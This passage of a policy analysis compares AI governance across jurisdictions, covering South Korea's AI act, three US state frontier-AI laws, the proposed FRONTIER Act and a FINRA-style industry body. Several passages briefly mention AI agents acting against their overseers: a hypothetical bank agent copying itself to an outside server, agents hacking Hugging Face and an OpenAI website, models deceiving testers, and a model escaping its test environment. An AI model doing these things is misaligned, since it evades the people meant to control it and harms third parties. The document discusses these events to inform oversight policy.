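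A count of written provisions cannot show whether companies file the required reports, or whether the body that receives them has staff to read them. A jurisdiction can also have many provisions but little power to enforce them. The researchers chose the 20 jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They also based their four areas partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

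The method captures layering but mostly misses conversion. It counts an older law only if the text deals with a harm specific to general-purpose AI. The GDPR would apparently fail that test, although Italy used it to block ChatGPT within days. These governments may therefore have more usable power over AI than the study shows.

### Many older bodies, few binding rules

The documents list 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for that purpose. The other 113, nearly four in five, are older. Of these, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI under the mandate they already had. Only nine of the 144 are classed as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those have no enforcement powers. These figures don't measure how much work each body does, so a ministry that appears once in a national strategy counts as much as a regulator that handles every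 case.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Brazil's come from criminal, judicial and electoral law and include duties on courts that use AI.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. They include France and Germany, which are less exposed than this suggests because the EU AI Act applies there directly. They also seem to include the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. The other seven are Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa.

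Governments can constrain what companies do even without a binding rule. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government is also a customer. But this pressure works best on companies that want to sell to the state or stay on good terms with it.

The gap between activity and legal force is widest for evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, and 90 allow or expect organisations to assess themselves. Only six are in binding law. By the researchers' count, two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. In their abstract, however, they omit the South Korean provision and say that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

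Eleven jurisdictions in the study have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. A national safety or evaluation institute that finds a dangerous ability has to persuade the developer or another part of government to act.

The prohibitions also follow older law. Of the 127, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban an ability. Prohibitions are most common where legislators could extend existing criminal or online-safety law, as with sexual images of children. Only one concerns weapons of mass destruction, and none concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These low counts partly reflect the study's method, which excludes national-security law, and the fact that ordinary laws against hacking or making nerve gas do not mention AI. But those ordinary laws punish the attacker and do not require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model could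 help an attack.

### What financial regulators can do

A quarter of the documents govern a single field, such as health, elections or online safety. The five that concern finance hold only 21 of the 382 provisions (about 5 per cent), but 15 of the 55 that the researchers class as enforceable guidance (27 per cent).

The researchers' explanation is that a financial regulator already has powers over banks and insurers, knows which firms they are, and routinely receives reports from them. It can therefore write to them about AI without waiting for a new law. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, issued guidance in February 2026 telling financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cyber-security of their AI suppliers every year. Although the guidance is not a statute, a bank that ignores it could lose its licence. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial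 Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience.

The definition partly explains this result. A recommendation counts as enforceable guidance if the body behind it has enforcement powers, and financial regulators nearly always do. India's document contributed nothing to the 15 because an advisory committee wrote it, not the regulator. The figures therefore show that financial regulators can follow up on their advice, but not that they have done so.

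The older reporting duties also still apply only to the kinds of incident they were written for. Suppose a bank's AI agent copies itself to an outside server and staff shut it down within an hour. If no customer lost money, no personal data leaked and no service failed, rules on fraud, privacy and outages may not require the bank to report the failure. It could still be the best available warning about the model, which other banks and perhaps a power company also use.

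Regulators can widen the range of events that trigger a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told financial firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes. India's computer emergency response team lists AI-assisted hacking among the events that organisations must report within six hours. South Korea's financial guidelines come closest to covering the bank's runaway agent, because they ask firms to report an AI incident that might grow into a risk to the financial system, even before it happens. But those guidelines are voluntary, and an agent that staff stopped within an hour might not seem serious enough to report.

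All these duties fall on organisations that use AI or suffer from its misuse. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers to report serious AI incidents. Only four provisions in the single-field documents call for evaluating the model itself, and none is enforceable.

An AI regulator could copy the financial supervision rules that make firms group related incidents to look for a common cause. No AI rule in the study requires this, and no body has the job of comparing failures across companies and models.

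### South Korea's new law and Britain's older ones

South Korea and the United Kingdom both have binding rules, but only South Korea's put duties on developers of the largest models.

| | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the study | 5 | 16 |
| Provisions | 16 | 44 |
| Binding provisions | 8 | 12 |
| Where the binding provisions are | A framework act on AI and its decree | Online Safety Act 2023; Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
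| Binding duty on model developers | Yes | No |

Britain extended its laws on online platforms and crime to cover some harms from AI. These provisions can deal with what people do with a model's output, but they place no duty on the model's developer. The government mostly assesses the wider risks itself, partly through its AI Security Institute. Britain's only provision on reporting serious incidents is a non-binding request that companies have a reporting procedure, and it does not include a request to report incidents.

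South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under Article 32, a company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a system is covered only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, uses the most advanced technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

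The EU's safety duties had applied since August 2025 when Korean officials called theirs a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Korea's duties cover fewer models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but falls outside Article 32, however dangerous it is. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025, while the decree was still a draft, that no Korean or foreign model yet reached the Korean threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, called such thresholds blunt and argued for oversight based on how systems perform.

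South Korea's AI act is new, but an existing ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, oversees it and also promotes the AI industry under it. In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the act's duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary pause on fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A pause gives companies time to learn the new rules. The multitask model would also predict a pause, because the ministry's industrial results are easier to see than its safety results.

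The ministry has since drafted a notice on how companies should comply with Article 32, and the notice could fill part of the act's gap on incident reporting. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked the ministry to delay the notice until it had finished its broader revision of the act.

It is not even clear which businesses the act covers. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the act defines them partly by whether they "provide" AI. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a lender that builds its own AI to judge loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI. Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the law to rule it out. A frontier developer that kept a model for its own staff might make the same argument.

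### Whether older bodies explain the weak duties

Schwab and colleagues suggest that these patterns are connected. Older bodies have authority over banks, platforms and public agencies, so the rules apply to organisations that use AI, while the new institutes that understand the models have no authority over anyone. The researchers call this a hypothesis for later research.

Their own cases show that the age of a body can't be the whole explanation. South Korea gave duties on developers to an existing ministry. The United Arab Emirates has two new AI bodies with enforcement powers, but no binding federal provision on general-purpose AI. South Korea and the EU both have a statute that puts duties on developers, regardless of who enforces it. Such statutes are hard to pass. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would bind developers, but none had passed by the end of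 July 2026. Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years. For these countries, the realistic alternative to using older bodies may have been no oversight at all.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post by Franklin (2026), also gives the hypothesis limited support. Franklin scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how well they covered 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average was 0.64. Franklin concluded that coverage follows what institutions can already do rather than the size of the risk. But the scores are one person's judgement, and the average gives a company's voluntary policy the same weight as the EU AI Act, so it is weak evidence about the law in any one country.

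Weak duties on developers may also be sensible. Anton Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining one abroad, and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues accept that many of the rules they found may reflect this aim rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. A government can tell its own hospitals and banks how to use a model much more easily than it can inspect a laboratory in California.

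That division of labour leaves each country dependent on the developer's own government for protection from dangers that arise before a model is deployed, or outside any deployment the country controls. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. The government judged that it had not received enough information about the break-in. Australia has 45 provisions in the study, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. In November the government announced plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers that want to do business in Australia, and to create a dedicated regulator. It has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when the law will start.

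## Who should enforce frontier AI law in the United States: state offices and federal proposals

Many of the companies that other governments depend on for warnings are American. Congress has never passed a law written for frontier models, but three states have. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. California and Illinois gave the work to offices that handle emergencies, while New York created a new office inside its financial regulator.

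All three laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey considers disclosure the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics of SB 53 thought even these requirements could burden developers and slow innovation.

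### What a developer must tell the state

The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty applies whether or not a model is sold, so it covers models that the EU's AI Act may miss.

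KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
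| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |

In each state the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise, but it can't make a company promise anything. The state laws partly solve this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, which the state can then enforce. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to obey.

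The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version sent to the House, counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's definition of loss of control also requires a death or injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

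When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured nobody and stole no customer data. Under definitions like these, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An overseer would want to know about a near miss like this. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still needs to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

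### Three different hosts

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it is used to receiving urgent reports and knows which authorities to call. But experience with wildfires doesn't help an official judge how much it matters that a model has deceived its testers. The state attorney general enforces the law, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year.

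New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises large companies and handles their confidential information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking and enforcement powers under the RAISE Act as broad. The new office reports to the department's superintendent and carries out only this law. This single mandate should protect its work from competition with bank supervision, much as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had its own mission inside the Federal Reserve.

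New York substantially amended its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the legislature's version imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

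Illinois went furthest on funding and audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The fees cover the state's costs of running the law, including any shortfall from earlier years, so the agency does not have to divert money from other work such as flood relief. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

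### The record so far

These offices have almost no public record yet. The New York law and the Illinois filing duty do not take effect until January 2027. California's law has applied since January 2026, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. Outsiders can read the frameworks on companies' websites, but they cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported or how officials responded.

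In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) complains that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and have left out important information, including cases of AI agents acting on their own. California has since passed two laws on auditing. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to undergo audits. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend by mid-November whether to add compulsory verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

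The careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* give a small indication of how hard it will be to staff such offices. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. So a state emergency office can hire people who know the subject, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees.

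### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

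| Tier | Which developers | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
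| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed verifier with access to records at any time |

The bill improves on the state laws in several ways. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a serious incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. Frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements. Because the tiers take account of spending, a heavily funded laboratory with few customers could be subject to most of the duties, even though the states' $500 million revenue test would exempt it.

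The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it. A dangerous model that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law until Congress amended it, much as ammonium nitrate stayed off the chemical lists.

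Verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. A verifier would have to be independent of the AI industry and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would choose and hire the verifier, and the test would be difficult to apply because nobody has a good way to weigh the value of a better chatbot against a small chance of an epidemic.

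The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and state what would end it. The developer could get a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

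Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department used export controls against it in June. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The word "imminent" may not limit the power much. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any that is foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that most dangerous models present such a risk today.

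The new official would have little independence. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the summary mentions no fixed term and lists no section on funding. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office and notes that the bill never mentions NIST's testing centre. An earlier draft had given the centre's director most of the Under Secretary's duties. According to the post, the centre is unlikely to work well soon because its director and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, have both left, but a new office in the same department is unlikely to do better. In November Trahan proposed revisions that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

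### How the brokers' regulator works

A different plan would leave much of the oversight to the industry. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis made his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan of this kind, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes both the proposal and the Bloomberg report.

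FINRA is a private, non-profit body funded by its members. It writes rules for brokers, inspects their books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It differs from a trade association with a code of conduct in two ways. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker cannot avoid the rules by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, also supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

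Compulsory membership would be hard to reproduce for AI because Congress would have to pass a law. Until then, a company could leave when it disliked a result. Even a compulsory scheme would bind only developers that wanted to release a model in the United States, and it would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that published a model's weights online.

The second condition, a strong public supervisor, is missing too. The SEC can judge FINRA's rules because it has its own securities experts and a body of law going back to the 1930s. It has no comparable experience with pathogens or deceptive models, and no AI safety statute to apply. If the SEC became the supervisor, it would be another existing institution given a second task, and it would depend on the industry body for most of what it knew about AI.

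The small number of companies makes this dependence worse. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. KPMG expects that only a few developers currently meet the state laws' thresholds. A body that drew its budget from five companies would find it hard to discipline any of them.

Even with both conditions in place, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. It and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business that FINRA said was outside its authority. An AI body that examined only planned releases could similarly miss problems with internal models.

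In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept the FINRA model as reasonable but warn that its success will depend on the details. They point out that the closest precedent for companies paying their own evaluators is the credit-rating industry, whose ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend using only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while having companies help pay for shared testing tools. They add that, unlike FINRA, such a body would handle some test results that are national security secrets, and that its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.

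### The companies' voluntary commitment

On 29 September the White House and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the voluntary document as a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argues that the United States needs a way to make AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest.

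The commitment took effect faster than a statute could have, but the FTC has no broken promise to act on if a company never signs or openly withdraws.

| | FRONTIER Act | FINRA-style body | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Commerce Department, with a new Under Secretary | New private body, probably under the SEC | The White House and the companies |
| Trigger | Size of the training run, then revenue and spending | A planned release | A company's decision to sign |
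| Powers | Rules, audits, fines and emergency orders | Testing before release; later, possibly a bar on release | None of its own |
| Funding | No funding section in the sponsor's summary | The industry | The companies' own resources |
| Independence | Secretary appoints the head; verifiers must be independent of the industry | Depends on the board, the source of money and the supervisor | Companies police themselves |
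| Effect on state law | Overrides state rules on frontier safety | Unsettled | None |

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed another framework for frontier AI in the autumn. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that such a law will help consumers and companies only if it replaces state rules with a single national set.

### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

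The dispute over state law has shaped the federal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state AI laws for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on the states.

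The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new duties on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI welcomed the narrower limits and the strong auditing provisions.

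Trahan's summary leaves it unclear whether the bill would replace existing state laws. It refers to "new" obligations but names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the section targets. If the bill did replace them, some state duties could end before the federal ones began, because large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent started.

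Supporters of a single national law say that 50 sets of rules would be costly and confusing. This argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for these three laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York chose to match California's rules, and KPMG thinks the shared requirements could become a national standard in practice. Companies can easily handle the remaining differences, such as whether they have 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident, by following the stricter rule. Still, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope can hold up legislation.

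Some companies support state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI's blueprint for a national law, published in June, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which Khan (2026) discusses as "reverse federalism". A developer can sincerely want rules and still prefer one regulator to several, especially if it helped draft the law that regulator would enforce.

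Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets a stricter test, under which a federal law should not override any state law on frontier AI unless it meets minimum conditions. Private assessors would need government approval, and the government would have to keep the power to act when they failed. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* treats state safety laws as temporary and would allow a similar federal law to replace them, but states would keep their authority over matters such as the electricity and water that data centres use.

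States may be most useful for the pressure they put on companies to accept federal law. American chemical makers accepted a stronger federal law only after states began to act. AI developers would lose a similar incentive if Congress blocked state laws in exchange for an unfunded federal office. To guard against a weak federal substitute, the Illinois law lets a company follow federal incident rules in place of the state's only if the federal rules are at least as strict and come with comparable audits. But a state cannot stop Congress from overriding its law.

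### What 24 experts expected

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked which legal measures would make a catastrophe less likely. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between. In January and February 2025, 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of measure over three rounds.

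The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more doubtful that most were feasible. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI the least promising. They saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years. The researchers concluded that progress might depend on states, companies and non-profits, and suggested legally protecting outside researchers who look for dangers.

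These are forecasts and judgements, not measurements of what any law achieved. A measure could also score badly because the experts thought legislators would never pass it, even if it would work. Their view of what legislators would pass is now partly out of date. They answered before any of the three state laws existed, and about a year and a half later Illinois made audits compulsory, with the support of two of the companies that would be audited. Their doubts about Congress have held up better so far.

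### Old committees and a new kind of risk

Congress also has to decide which of its committees should oversee the work. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and then to Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte also sponsors the Science committee's bill on the NIST testing centre. That bill would allow but not require the Secretary of Commerce to study whether the centre should become a separate agency (House Science Committee, 2026). Passing both bills as they stand could leave the Commerce Department with an AI Under Secretary who has powers over companies and a separate centre with expertise in testing models, with no clear link between them.

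The case for using existing committees and agencies is that they know the industries where AI can do damage. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers shouldn't be expected to manage the risk alone. For example, a banking regulator can require banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks regardless of who built the model, and a banking committee can ask whether the banks have done so.

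The opposing view is that existing agencies were designed for a time when banks, power stations and laboratories posed separate dangers. One frontier model can threaten all three, and the evidence may exist only inside the company that trained it. A bank supervisor will not find out that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment. The two views are compatible if existing agencies oversee uses of AI and a single body oversees the models. That body would need a congressional committee that asks about its work even when nothing has gone wrong. A joint committee could draw on members from several fields, but it would have to win authority from the committees that now hold it, which could delay the law it was meant to oversee.

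The current bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, within days of New York's law taking effect. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to be more willing to regulate AI but thinks any bill will have to be light enough to survive a presidential veto.
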